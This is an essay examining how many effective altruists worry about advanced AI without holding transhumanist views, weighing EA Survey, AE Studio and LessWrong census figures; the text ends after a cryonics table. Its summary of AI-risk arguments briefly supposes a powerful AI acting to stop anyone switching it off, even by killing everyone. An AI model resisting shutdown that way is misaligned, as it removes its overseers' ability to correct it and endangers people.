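# Effective altruists' concern about advanced AI, with and without transhumanist beliefs

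## The claim and the groups it concerns

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then act on it. Many effective altruists consider advanced artificial intelligence (AI) a leading danger to humanity. Critics argue that this fear belongs to a package of ideologies built around transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go far beyond present human limits. Ozy Brennan rejected this claim in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a 2024 essay in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan wrote that it is "not uncommon" for an effective altruist to accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism, an early organised form of transhumanism.

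Brennan gave no count and cited no survey to support the claim. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* offers similar evidence. Its author, an effective altruist, admits to not knowing what roughly half of the ideologies on the critics' list are, and adds that most effective altruists the author knows don't know either. These impressions deserve some weight because they come from people who have met many effective altruists. But people choose their company, so someone who finds transhumanism strange may have few transhumanist friends.

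The question has become political. In September 2026, Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* reported that the Trump administration had attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom". Two months later, Williams's *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* made nearly the opposite complaint, that effective altruists are too open to handing the future to AI, and called on "humanists" to take the lead. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, repeats the critics' account of the field's ideological roots. Each complaint attributes a belief to a whole movement, so each depends partly on how many members hold that belief.

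### Effective altruism and the views around it

Effective altruists try to find which uses of their limited money and working years would help others most. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* describes two parts: working out the answer with evidence and careful reasoning, and then acting on it. A standard example is donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides cheap insecticide-treated bednets. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA press kit* lists the major causes as global health and development, animal welfare, biosecurity and AI safety. It also reports that global health and development received more than 60% of the grant dollars that organisations associated with the movement gave out from 2012 to 2023. This shows that a typical effective altruist may work on something other than AI, though it doesn't measure how many members worry about AI now. The Centre's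 chief executive, Zach Robinson, made the same distinction in 2024 in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*, writing that "EA is not AI safety; EA is not longtermism."

AI concern is the view that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that preventing this deserves high priority. Someone who thinks the catastrophe is possible but sees no reason to put it ahead of other problems does not hold AI concern. Brennan explains the usual worry by comparison with an ordinary computer program, which its owners can switch off when it malfunctions badly, then look for the fault. Developers may one day build an extraordinarily powerful AI system without knowing how to make it do what they want, and it might act to prevent anyone from switching it off, even by killing everyone. The Future of Life Institute expressed this concern in 2023 when it called on laboratories to pause,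 for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. A person can hold AI concern without being certain of doom. Many effective altruists, even in AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill us all, according to Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go far beyond present human limits of lifespan, intelligence and body. A posthuman is a being so altered, or so differently made, that it no longer counts as human in the present sense. Cryonics is one example of transhumanism in practice. Customers of Alcor, an American organisation, arrange for it to preserve their bodies at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that later technology can revive them. The example comes from a critic, the philosopher Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and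 Nightmares* (2023), which names the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the customers.

Torres and Brennan are opponents who define transhumanism in nearly the same way, but the difference would affect a count of transhumanists. Brennan defines it as the belief that we should develop and use "human enhancement" technologies, with benefits ranging from indefinitely long lives to mathematical skill equal to John von Neumann's. Torres gives a stricter definition in a later post, *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, which requires the belief that we should radically reengineer humanity and so create one or more posthuman species. Someone who wants everyone to be as good at mathematics as von Neumann wants enhancement but not a new species, and so would be a transhumanist by Brennan's definition but probably not by Torres's. Torres adds that many transhumanists never use the name because the view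 is so ordinary around them that they see no need to announce it. If that is right, a survey that counts only self-described transhumanists will undercount them.

Extropianism was the organised transhumanist movement of the late 1980s and early 1990s. Max More founded it, and its adherents valued perpetual progress, self-transformation, rational thinking and intelligent technology. More's "The Extropian Principles" (1998) is a typical document. Few people call themselves Extropians today, so it is not surprising for an effective altruist not to accept extropianism. Moreover, if extropianism is one form of transhumanism, anyone who rejects transhumanism also rejects extropianism, so Brennan's claim depends mainly on transhumanism. However, Brennan defines extropianism as the belief that we should settle space and create or become innumerable kinds of posthuman minds. By that definition, someone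 who wanted AI systems to settle space but had no interest in enhancing human beings would be an extropian without being a transhumanist.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Brennan illustrates the idea by asking whether drivers should pay more for petrol now so that an island does not sink beneath the sea a century from now. Anyone who says yes gives some weight to people who do not yet exist, and a longtermist gives them a great deal. This leads many longtermists to worry about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that many of them, when pressed to name such risks, put AI first for this century. Longtermism concerns how much the future matters, so a person can hold it while wanting future people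 to be much like present ones. Not all effective altruists hold it, and the Centre for Effective Altruism tells journalists that many disagree with it, though the Centre, too, gives no number.

The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a website that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and around related blogs. Its members try to reason better and reach true beliefs, and they are willing to accept uncomfortable conclusions if an argument leads to them. In a well-known example, Yudkowsky argued that torturing one person would be preferable to getting dust specks in the eyes of enough people, if the number were enormous, because the tiny harms would add up to more. Rationalists and effective altruists overlap, but a person can belong to only one of the groups, for example by giving a tenth of their income to malaria charities without having heard of LessWrong.

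### What Brennan was answering

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that superhuman machine intelligence will transform history), cosmism (a vision of minds spreading through space, close to extropianism), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru treat these as one bundle, with transhumanism as its "backbone". Brennan made the claim in reply, objecting that Torres writes as if everyone who believes one of these ideas believes them all.

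Torres denies having meant that, and does not count every effective altruist as a "TESCREAList". In Torres's later account, the label fits only people who think we ought to create posthumans. The label therefore excludes the kind of person Brennan describes, an effective altruist who fears AI but does not think we should create posthumans. Both writers can agree that such people may exist, but they disagree about how many there are, or at least about whether there are enough to matter. Torres does not give a count either. Torres asserts that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, but that claim is about one place and its industry, and effective altruists live all over the world.

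### Three readings of "commonly"

"Not uncommon" means fairly common, which could be understood in at least three ways here. Let *N* be the number of effective altruists, *A* the number who are concerned about advanced AI, and *B* the number who are concerned about it but don't accept transhumanism. The claim could mean that *B* is large in absolute terms, that it is a large share of all effective altruists (*B*/*N*), or that it is a large share of those concerned about advanced AI (*B*/*A*).

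Suppose that a group of 100 effective altruists contains 20 people with AI concern, and that 5 of the 20 are transhumanists. The other 15 fit Brennan's description. They make up only 15% of the group, so AI concern without transhumanism is rather unusual among effective altruists at large. But they make up 75% of those with AI concern, so it is the normal case among the people whom the dispute is about. The philosopher Peter Singer (2026) writes in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* that the movement consists of "tens of thousands of people". If it had 30,000 members in the same proportions, 4,500 of them would fit Brennan's description.

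The answers move in opposite directions if 80 of the 100 people in the invented group are concerned about AI and 48 of those 80 are transhumanists.

| | 20 hold AI concern | 80 hold AI concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI concern with transhumanism | 5 | 48 |
| AI concern without transhumanism (*B*) | 15 | 32 |
| Share of all 100 (*B*/*N*) | 15% | 32% |
| Share of those with AI concern (*B*/*A*) | 75% | 40% |

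The number of people who fit Brennan's description has more than doubled, and so has their share of the whole group. Yet 60% of people with AI concern are now transhumanists, so a critic who assumed that any one of them was a transhumanist would be right more often than not. A defender could cite the 32 people who fit the description and a critic could cite the 60%, and both figures would be correct. Since *A* can never exceed *N*, the share of people who fit the description can never be smaller among those with AI concern than among all effective altruists.

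The wording does not settle which reading Brennan intended. "Not uncommon" is weaker than "usual", and could fairly describe a combination found in one effective altruist out of six or seven. Even a handful of exceptions would refute the view that whoever holds one of the beliefs holds them all. The more careful critic claims only that the beliefs probably go together. That claim depends on the share of effective altruists concerned about AI who are not transhumanists, which is the chance of being wrong when someone hears an effective altruist warn about AI and infers a transhumanist. The absolute number matters too, because several thousand people are enough to staff organisations and to make a blanket description unfair to many, whatever their percentage.

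Two further points of wording affect all three figures. First, Brennan wrote of people who do not accept transhumanism, which is a weaker condition than rejecting it. It covers effective altruists who dislike the idea of posthumans and those who have never thought about it. If a survey offers "unsure" or "no opinion" as an answer, counting those answers as non-acceptance will therefore give a larger *B* than counting only opponents. Second, effective altruism is a decentralised movement, and *N* depends on who counts as a member. The Centre for Effective Altruism reports over 60,000 subscribers to its newsletter and 2,033 people at its London conference in May 2026. Newsletter readers and conference attendees may well differ in how much they worry about AI, so a percentage that holds for one group need not hold for the other.

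Judging the claim requires measuring how many effective altruists are concerned about AI, how many hold transhumanist beliefs, and how many do both, since the first two totals alone do not show the overlap. These figures do not explain why people hold their beliefs, so it is also necessary to examine whether the arguments for AI concern depend on a transhumanist premise, and whether effective altruists adopted the concern from transhumanists. Effective altruists should then be compared with people outside the movement who fear AI, and with transhumanists who do not. All of this evidence is needed to decide soundly whether to treat these communities as one movement.

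## How many effective altruists treat AI risk as a priority

The best available count comes from the EA Survey, a recurring questionnaire open to anyone who considers themselves involved in effective altruism. Rethink Charity ran the first survey in 2014, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs it now, according to *Effective Altruism Survey*, an entry on the movement's web forum.

Respondents to the EA Survey rate each cause on a five-point scale (Elsey and Moss, 2024, *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*). A 1 means that effective altruists should devote no resources to the cause, a 2 that it deserves some resources but isn't a priority, and a 3 that it deserves significant resources, but less than the top priorities. A 4 means that it is a near-top priority, and a 5 that it is the top priority.

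The most recent EA Survey opened on 9 December 2024, and Rethink Priorities published its results on cause priorities almost a year later, according to the list of posts by David Moss, who leads the organisation's survey department. The answers are therefore about two years old and predate the political attacks of 2026.

### The 2024 ratings

About 1,850 of the 2,078 people who took the survey in 2024 rated the causes. Around 70% of them rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and around 70% did the same for global health and poverty. AI risks received slightly more top ratings (35%) than global health and poverty (30%). Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that biosecurity came next, with 62% rating it top or near-top, and that only about 35% rated climate change that highly.

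Ballan describes AI risks as slightly more likely than global health to be the "single top cause". But respondents could give a 5 to several causes, and some must have done so, because the shares giving a 5 to AI risks (35%), global health (30%), animal welfare (21%), biosecurity (15%) and mental health (5%) add up to 106%. So fewer than 35% may have placed AI above every other cause.

AI concern requires giving the danger high priority, which the ratings measure fairly directly. AI risks received a 5 from 35% of respondents and a 4 or 5 from 70%. The wider count seems closer to the definition, since someone who calls a cause a near-top priority is putting it ahead of most others. But 70% is probably a little too high, because "AI risks" is a broad label, and a respondent who worried mainly about surveillance or lost jobs could also have chosen a 5. A follow-up question about which risks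 respondents had in mind would show by how much.

The people who did not answer are a larger source of doubt. Respondents chose to take part, and Rethink Priorities says that nobody knows the movement's true make-up, so it cannot check how well they represent it. A figure of 70% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points only if the 1,850 respondents were a random sample. Suppose the movement has 30,000 members and only 40% of those who did not respond would rate AI as highly. The true share would then be about 42%, and the survey results do not rule this out. To detect such an error, researchers would have to survey people drawn at random from a fairly complete list, such as newsletter subscribers or people who have pledged donations, and follow up with those who did not reply.

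### The rise since 2015

In 2015 global health and poverty was clearly the leading cause. Hurford and Barnett reported that, in the 2017 survey, effective altruists were becoming more favourable toward AI and less likely to rate poverty as a top or near-top cause. In 2019, 62% of respondents still rated poverty as top or near-top, compared with somewhere between 44% and 49% for AI risk, judging by the ranges in Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*. The two causes were roughly level by 2022 and remained so in 2024. Only AI risks and animal welfare gained in average rating between those two surveys.

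Changes in the questionnaire make some comparisons between years unreliable. In 2018 Rethink Priorities told respondents to choose only one top priority. In 2019 they could choose several, and 278 of the 1,687 people who named any top priority chose more than one. The share giving AI a 5, the top-priority rating, could therefore have risen between those years even if nobody thought AI was more important than before. The combined share of 4s and 5s is more reliable for comparison, because people who could not give a second 5 would probably have given a 4.

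The surveys also reach mostly different people each time. Moss tried to match the 2022 respondents with those of 2024 by account and email address, and found fewer than a quarter of them in the later survey. Some had presumably left the movement, while others skipped the survey or used a new address. The rise in AI's rating could come from people changing their minds, from newcomers who already cared about AI, or from the departure of people who did not.

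### Engaged members and the rest

People who are more involved in the movement give AI higher priority. Survey respondents rate their own engagement on a five-level scale, and the description of the highest level mentions helping to lead a local group or working at an organisation aligned with effective altruism. Elsey and Moss count the top two levels as high engagement and the other three as low. They also group AI risk with biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks as "longtermist" causes, and global poverty with mental health as "neartermist" ones.

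| | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rating to a longtermist cause only (2022) | 47% | 26% |
| Highest rating to a neartermist cause only (2022) | 13% | 31% |
| Average share of resources for longtermist causes (2024) | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Average share for near-term, human-focused causes (2024) | 29.6% | 45.8% |

The resource figures come from a separate question, first asked in this form in 2024, in which respondents divided the movement's resources among broad groups of causes. On average, respondents gave 35.0% to longtermist causes, 36.6% to near-term human-focused causes, 24.3% to near-term animal-focused causes and 10.0% to other causes. These averages add up to about 106%, so they are best treated as approximate. The longtermist share covers every global catastrophic risk, not only AI. Elsey and Moss report a supplementary survey from the winter of 2023–24 that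 covered AI risk separately. Its roughly 600 respondents gave AI risk 23.2% of resources on average and global health and development 29.7%.

Rethink Priorities suspects that less engaged people are also less likely to take the survey. If so, the overall results lean toward the views of the highly engaged, but the size of the distortion is easy to estimate. Suppose that only 20% of the movement is highly engaged. The average share of resources for longtermist causes would then be

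0.2 × 38.9% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 31.5%

instead of 35.0%. That is a small correction, though it assumes that the less engaged people who answered think like those who did not.

By the same method, a shift toward highly engaged respondents explains only a little of the rise in support for AI. The highly engaged made up 44% of respondents in 2019 and 55% in 2022. If each group had held its 2022 views throughout, this change would have raised the share giving their highest rating only to a longtermist cause from about 35% to 38%. Moss adds, in the discussion below that post, that support for AI grew in both groups over the period.

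One reader objected that the engagement scale mostly measures direct work, so someone with an ordinary job who donates much of their salary to malaria charities would count as less engaged, even if they were just as committed. Moss agreed that engagement is different from commitment, but reported a similar pattern with other measures. Even people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to donate, favoured longtermist causes more than other respondents.

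The reason for this pattern is also unclear. Involvement may persuade people that AI matters, or people who disagree may lose interest and leave. Some evidence supports the second explanation, since in 2019 respondents' second most common reason for becoming less interested in the movement was differing views on causes. In either case, anyone who judges effective altruists by the people who run the movement's organisations will overestimate how many make AI their priority.

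Using 2019 data, Rethink Charity estimated that the odds of giving AI risk a top rating were 2.5 times as high for members of the rationalist community LessWrong as for non-members, after allowing for other characteristics. If a non-member had a 20% chance of giving that rating, an otherwise similar member would have a chance of about 38%. The statistical models explained at most 11% of the variation in ratings, so membership is a poor guide to what any individual thinks.

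### Longtermism and AI priority

In 2022 the survey first included a question on whether the effects of our actions on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good. Elsey and Moss found that 46% of respondents agreed and 37% disagreed. The answers peaked at "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree", so the average describes few respondents well. In 2024 agreement fell by only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and the two peaks remained.

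These figures depend heavily on wording. In 2020, when the survey worded longtermism differently, 68.5% agreed and 17.7% disagreed. The difference is more likely due to the stronger statement than to many people changing their minds within two years. That statement calls the long-term future *the most important* consideration, while longtermism requires only that it be a key moral priority.

Even so, the totals show that many respondents rate AI highly without accepting the strong statement. If 70% make AI a top or near-top priority and 46% agree with the statement, at least 24% of respondents prioritise AI without agreeing, which is about a third of those who prioritise it. The true share is probably higher, because the 24% figure assumes that everyone who agreed with the statement also prioritised AI. The two figures come from different years, but agreement had declined slightly by 2024,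 which gives no reason to lower the estimate.

Effective altruists who hold longtermist views also tend to prioritize AI risk. In the 2022 data, the correlation between agreement with the statement and a preference for longtermist over neartermist causes was 0.457. This is fairly strong for a single survey question, but the answers account for only about a fifth of the variation in that preference. According to Moss, willingness to support interventions with a low probability of success but a high impact predicted the preference about equally well. Agreement with a statement about the future value of digital minds was also associated with this preference.

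Someone might prioritise AI without being a longtermist. If advanced AI could kill everyone within ten years, the victims would include nearly everyone alive today, so a person who gave no weight to future generations would still have reason to prevent it. When a reader made this point about the 2024 results, Moss replied that respondents who rated AI highly allocated almost twice as much to the longtermist group of causes as others did. That is weaker evidence of longtermism than it seems, because the questionnaire labelled the group "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", and a person who cared about AI only for the sake of people now living would also have had to put it there. Answers to the question about the long-term future itself are better evidence that longtermism and prioritising AI are linked, though there are many exceptions.

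### The AE Studio survey

A smaller survey from early 2024 seems to contradict the EA Survey. AE Studio, an organisation that does its own research on aligning AI with human intentions, recruited about 250 effective altruists through posts on LessWrong and the movement's forum. Eligible respondents had to work more than five hours a week on one of the movement's causes. According to AE Studio's *Survey for EAs*, the questionnaire took five to ten minutes, and the organisation promised to give $40 to a charity of each eligible respondent's choice.

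Respondents rated how promising they found each cause, from 1 ("very unpromising") to 5 ("very promising"). They rated global health and development and animal welfare above AI risk, which averaged 3.84. They also predicted how the community would answer, and expected AI risk to rank near the top, with an average of 4.43. About 25% agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, and about 45% disagreed.

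Moss objected that AI risk was well ahead of animal welfare in the EA Survey, which had much larger samples from a wider section of the community. AE Studio answered that its own sample differed because it consisted almost entirely of active members. Moss replied that this could not explain the disagreement, because the EA Survey's more than 500 employees of effective altruist organisations and 800 people doing direct work both ranked AI risk and biosecurity highest. If activity explained the difference, AE Studio's respondents should have rated AI *more* highly than the average member.

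Moss was right about activity, but another difference between the samples matters more. AE Studio surveyed technical alignment researchers separately and designed its survey of effective altruists for people outside that work, so the effective altruist sample left out many of the people most likely to put AI first. Including them may raise the average only modestly, but that could change a close ranking. For example, if alignment researchers were 15% of a group and all gave AI a 5, while everyone else averaged 3.84, the group's average would be about 4.0.

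One effective altruist, who gave away all income above a certain level and volunteered a few hours a month, complained that the five-hour rule excluded such people. AE Studio conceded that the wording was poor and invited them to answer anyway, though without the $40 donation. This flaw probably doesn't explain the low ratings for AI. Less engaged effective altruists are more likely to do good mainly by donating, and they give AI lower priority in the EA Survey, so recruiting more of them would probably have lowered AI's rating further.

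The two surveys also used different questions. AE Studio asked how promising each cause was, and a respondent could call all of them promising, whereas the EA Survey's questions about resources required choosing between causes. Moss suggested that "promising" might also bring to mind a young field with room to grow, although this doesn't fit global health, which is old and large. AE Studio accepted that the EA Survey was the better guide to action because it had a larger sample and more precise questions about resources. The EA Survey is also clearly preferable for estimating how many effective altruists prioritise AI. AE Studio's result is still useful as a warning against relying on reputation, since even active members overestimated how highly their peers would rate AI. Its respondents did not dismiss the danger, as their average rating of 3.84 is close to "somewhat promising".

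### Priority and probability

EA Survey respondents who rate AI risk highly are saying that resources should go to it, not that they expect a disaster. The Trump administration has complained, as Forlini reported, that effective altruists promote AI "doom", and a critic might cite the 70% as proof that most of them expect it. But a cause can deserve a great deal of money even if the disaster is unlikely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is then 400 million, which could easily justify a 5 on the scale, even though this person thinks humanity will very likely survive.

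Many effective altruists are open to this kind of reasoning. Elsey and Moss report that in the 2022 survey, 66% were comfortable supporting interventions with a low probability of success and a high impact, while 19% were not. Fewer were willing to follow expected values strictly. Only 37% endorsed being roughly neutral about risk even if this made them more likely to achieve nothing, and 41% disagreed.

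Olvera calls those who put the chance of human extinction from AI above 50% a loud minority within AI safety. In Olvera's experience, people in the field who are asked "how likely is doom?" tend to answer with specific worries, such as attacks on power grids or the spread of biological weapons. Olvera suspects that many of the loudest pessimists privately think the chance is smaller, and express certainty to spur others to act. These are one insider's impressions, and the suspicion about private beliefs would be hard to test. Asking respondents for a probability alongside their priority rating would be much easier. Without a probability, a low rating is ambiguous, because a person who thinks catastrophe is certain and unpreventable may see no point in spending money on it.

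## How many effective altruists hold transhumanist views

Nobody seems to have published a count of the transhumanists among effective altruists. The nearest figures come from survey questions about related topics, such as the value of digital minds (minds that run on computers) and plans for cryonics. These figures range from about 3% to about a third. The questions cover different beliefs, and some were answered by readers of LessWrong, only some of whom are effective altruists. Any estimate therefore depends on what a person must believe to count as a transhumanist.

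### Five thresholds

A person could hold transhumanist views by at least five standards, which run roughly from weak to strong:

1. Permission: people should be free to enhance themselves.
2. Radical enhancement: it would be good for people to go far beyond present human limits.
3. Personal use: one wants such technology for oneself, for example through cryonics or uploading (copying one's mind onto a computer).
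4. Posthuman value: most of the value of the future lies in the lives of posthumans or digital minds.
5. Self-description: one calls oneself a transhumanist.

Thinking that enhancement should be permitted is a very weak test of transhumanism. Someone who would let adults take a drug that doubled their memory, for the same reason they would let them get tattoos, meets it without having any hopes for the future of the species. Brennan's definition, on which we should develop and use enhancement technologies, is stricter and comes close to radical enhancement. Torres's is stricter still, because it requires the belief that we should create a posthuman species.

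The two communities' reference pages are closer to Brennan. LessWrong's *Transhumanism* defines the view as favouring human enhancement, "especially beyond current human limitations". EA Forum's *Transhumanism* describes a movement that advocates research on enhancement technologies, above all those that could greatly extend life, improve wellbeing or increase intelligence. Neither definition requires a transhumanist to want a new species, plan to use the technology personally, or think that posthumans matter more than people. Because LessWrong's definition says "especially", it could also include someone who wants only modest improvements, such as a safe drug for better concentration.

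The order of the thresholds is only rough, because a person can pass a strong one and fail a weaker one. A woman who signs up for cryonics because she wants another forty years with her husband passes personal use, but she may not want anybody to become more than human. A philosopher may conclude that most of the future's value lies in digital minds, because computers could one day host far more minds than the Earth could feed. He passes posthuman value, but he may find enhancement distasteful and refuse to have his own mind copied. A doctor who hopes that everyone will live to 200 but thinks cryonics is a waste of money passes permission and radical enhancement, and fails personal use if the researcher takes cryonics as the test. These three people might not think of themselves as transhumanists.

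Extropianism adds to these beliefs a desire for expansion and, in More's original version, optimism about technology. A person who wanted to live for 500 years in a small, stable society that never left Earth would be a transhumanist but not an extropian. Brennan's extropian wants us to settle space and to create or become posthuman minds. This goes beyond posthuman value, because a person can think such minds would have enormous value without thinking we should set out to make them. Someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe may also find More's optimism hard to share.

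There seems to be no survey figure for extropianism among effective altruists, and the movement now looks mostly historical. Two posts on LessWrong's list about transhumanism have the movement's magazine, *Extropy*, in their titles, one about rescuing its archives and the other a review of it.

### The missing direct question

Rethink Priorities came closest to asking about transhumanism directly in 2022, when it added eight statements about ideas to the EA Survey and asked respondents whether they agreed with each. The statements, which Elsey and Moss list in *EA Survey*, concern the long-term future, interventions with a low chance of success, neutrality about risk, deference to experts, learning from effective altruists with other priorities, digital minds and, in two versions, the pain of ants. None mentions human enhancement, longer lives or transhumanism. Rethink Priorities repeated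 the same eight statements in 2024 and has little room to add more. To save space, it already asks about politics and diet only in alternate years.

LessWrong's readers have run a census of their community in most years since 2009, and a volunteer who writes as Screwtape has organised it since 2022. In 2024 Screwtape asked about membership of eleven communities, including effective altruism, forecasting and the audience of a rationalist podcast, but not transhumanism. In 2022 respondents could write in a community, and one person wrote "Transhumanism", according to Screwtape's *2022 Survey Results*.

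One person out of 186 respondents is about half a percent, but this is almost no evidence of how common the belief is. People mostly choose from the listed options, and Screwtape remarks that write-ins usually attract fewer answers. The question was also about communities, so a convinced transhumanist who had never been to a transhumanist meeting would have had no reason to mention transhumanism.

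Astral Codex Ten, a blog by Scott Alexander with many rationalist readers, runs a much larger survey. *ACX Survey Results 2024* reports that 5,981 people took it that year and about 5,500 of them agreed to share their answers publicly. The post gives no figure for transhumanism, but it links to a spreadsheet of the public answers, from which Alexander removed some material for privacy, including some of the political and sexual questions. *ACX Survey Results 2025* offers a similar download. These files keep each respondent's answers together, so anyone who found a suitable question in them could check how effective altruists answered it. The result would describe only effective altruists who read the blog and took its survey, a narrower group than the movement.

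Counting effective altruists' posts about transhumanism is no substitute for a survey. The EA Forum's page on transhumanism lists about forty posts, including proposals to treat genetic enhancement and brain preservation as causes worth funding. But it also lists a link to an essay attacking the movement, because a post only has to seem relevant to somebody to be tagged. Even the supportive posts could come from a few dozen enthusiasts, while effective altruists number in the tens of thousands.

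Even an accurate count of people who call themselves transhumanists would be an unreliable guide to what people believe. In February 2024, Kaj Sotala published "Why I no longer identify as transhumanist" on LessWrong. A yes-or-no question about the label would have counted Sotala as a transhumanist before the change and not afterwards, but the answers would not show whether any of Sotala's beliefs about enhancement had changed. People drop labels because they have lost interest, dislike others who use them, or find that the word has come to suggest things they never believed. Someone could stop using the label for any of these reasons and still want a treatment that stops ageing.

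The opposite case, someone who holds transhumanist beliefs but never adopts the label, may be more common. Torres thinks so, as mentioned earlier, and the title of Yudkowsky's essay "Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism" suggests a reason. People who see wanting longer and healthier lives as ordinary humanism hardly need a special word for it. A survey question about the label would measure self-description almost perfectly, but it would probably underestimate support for radical enhancement. The underestimate may also have grown since critics began using the word as an accusation. If fewer people called themselves transhumanists in a later survey, researchers would have to ask about particular technologies to find out whether opinions had changed or only people's willingness to use the name.

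### A scale that could measure it

Brooks, Rehbein and colleagues found no agreed way to measure transhumanism when they studied it among science-fiction fans, so they wrote a short questionnaire about particular technologies (*Don't be too proud of this technological terror you've constructed*, 2024). Their 6,840 respondents were anime fans, Star Wars fans, furries (fans of animal characters with human traits) and, for comparison, college students. Men were the most likely to endorse transhumanism, and endorsement was also relatively high among Star Wars fans and furries.

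The scale has five items, each with answers from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Brooks and colleagues ask whether people should:

- support cloning as a way to extend life
- use gene therapies against ageing
- upload their minds to a supercomputer before they die
- enhance human abilities with nanotechnology
- use technology to evolve humankind

Respondents can answer without knowing the word "transhumanism", which is an advantage because the general public is mostly unaware of it, according to earlier research cited by Brooks and colleagues. The items are mainly about radical enhancement. The one about uploading also relates to personal use, although thinking that people should upload their minds is not quite the same as wanting to do it. No item covers posthuman value or self-description, so researchers would have to add questions to study those.

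The item on gene therapy probably overcounts transhumanists, since a person may agree with it because they see ageing as a set of diseases and want nothing beyond good medicine. The word "should" probably has the opposite effect, since someone who hopes to upload their own mind but would never urge others to do so might well answer 2.

A single average would also hide differences between respondents. Suppose one respondent answers 4 to everything, while another gives 7 to gene therapies and nanotechnology, 4 to evolving humankind, and 1 to cloning and uploading. Both average 4, but the first has no opinion, while the second strongly supports improving the body and rejects any attempt to copy it. Publishing the answers to each item would be better. An average also measures the degree of support, while the dispute is about how many people hold these views. Counting them would require a cut-off,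 which should be chosen before anyone sees the data because a critic and a defender could otherwise each pick the one that suited them.

Five items would take respondents about a minute. Rethink Priorities could put them in a supplementary survey like the one of 2023–24, which had about 600 respondents. If those respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on a result near 50% would be about four percentage points, precise enough to tell a small minority from a majority. Asking respondents whether they call themselves transhumanists would also test Torres's suspicion that the label misses people. Torres would be right if many respondents favoured most of the technologies but did not call themselves transhumanists. If hardly anyone fit that description, the label would be a better measure than it now seems.

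### The value of digital minds

The best available evidence is from the EA Survey, in which respondents rated how far they agreed that most of the expected value of the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings. Elsey and Moss report that in 2022, 27% agreed, 43% disagreed, and 30% neither agreed nor disagreed.

This statement is a fairly direct test of posthuman value, but it is not a test of what anyone wants. Expected value is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability, so an unlikely outcome can dominate the total if it is large enough. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of a future with a quadrillion (10¹⁵) digital minds, and a 90% chance of a future with a hundred billion (10¹¹) more biological people and no digital minds, and values every life equally. The expected numbers of lives are

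digital: 0.1 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁴

biological: 0.9 × 10¹¹ = 9 × 10¹⁰

Digital minds make up more than 99.9% of the total. This person ought to agree with the statement, even though they think a digital future is unlikely. They may also have no interest in enhancing human beings.

The answers to other questions suggest that many people did reason in this way. Elsey and Moss found that people who agreed with the statement about digital minds also tended to agree with three of the other statements, on the long-term future, low-probability interventions and neutrality about risk. The correlations among the four ranged from 0.21 to 0.47, and a statistical analysis that looks for groups of related answers placed all four in one group. None of the other three concerns changing human nature. All four involve a willingness to accept conclusions based on large numbers and small probabilities. Some of the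 27% surely look forward to a posthuman future, but others probably agreed only because of an expected-value calculation.

Another reason the statement overestimates transhumanism is that digital minds need not come from human minds. If they were all AI systems, and humans lived alongside them much as they do now, someone could agree with the statement and still oppose every form of human enhancement.

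In other cases the statement undercounts transhumanists, because it covers only nonbiological beings. A respondent who hoped that people would use gene therapy to live for a thousand years, and thought that these people would account for most of the future's value, would have had to disagree with it. So would someone who was enthusiastic about human enhancement but doubted that a computer could ever feel anything. The doctor who wants everyone to live to 200 would probably be among the 43%. The 43% is therefore not the share of effective altruists who reject transhumanism.

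Agreement was higher among men, younger people and highly engaged respondents. The survey probably overrepresents highly engaged people, so the figure for all effective altruists is likely to be somewhat below 27%. Respondents who agreed with the statement tended to give higher priority to AI risk and lower priority to global poverty and climate change. Agreement was much less closely related to support for biosecurity or nuclear security.

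In 2024 average agreement rose by about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale, equivalent to one respondent in ten moving up a single step. If all of them had moved from neutral to mild agreement, the share who agreed would have risen from 27% to 37%. If they had all moved from strong to mild disagreement, it would have stayed at 27%. The real movement was presumably a mixture, which would put agreement at around 30%. The average respondent remained mildly sceptical, and the most common answers were "strongly disagree" and "neither agree nor disagree".

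Brennan's claim is about people who do not accept transhumanism, which includes those who are neutral as well as those who reject it. In 2022, 73% of the effective altruists who answered were neutral or disagreed with the statement about posthuman value, although well under half disagreed.

### Cryonics and the LessWrong censuses

Cryonics is the usual test of whether people use transhumanist technology themselves, since arranging it takes money and paperwork. The LessWrong census includes a question about it, and the results have been fairly steady.

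| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents to the census | 186 | 558 | 279 |
| Signed up or finishing the paperwork | 2.9% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Would like to sign up but have not | 32.6% | 29.1% | 25.2% |
| Still considering it | 32.0% | 33.8% | 36.3% |
| Do not want to sign up | 29.1% | 28.9% | 29.8% |

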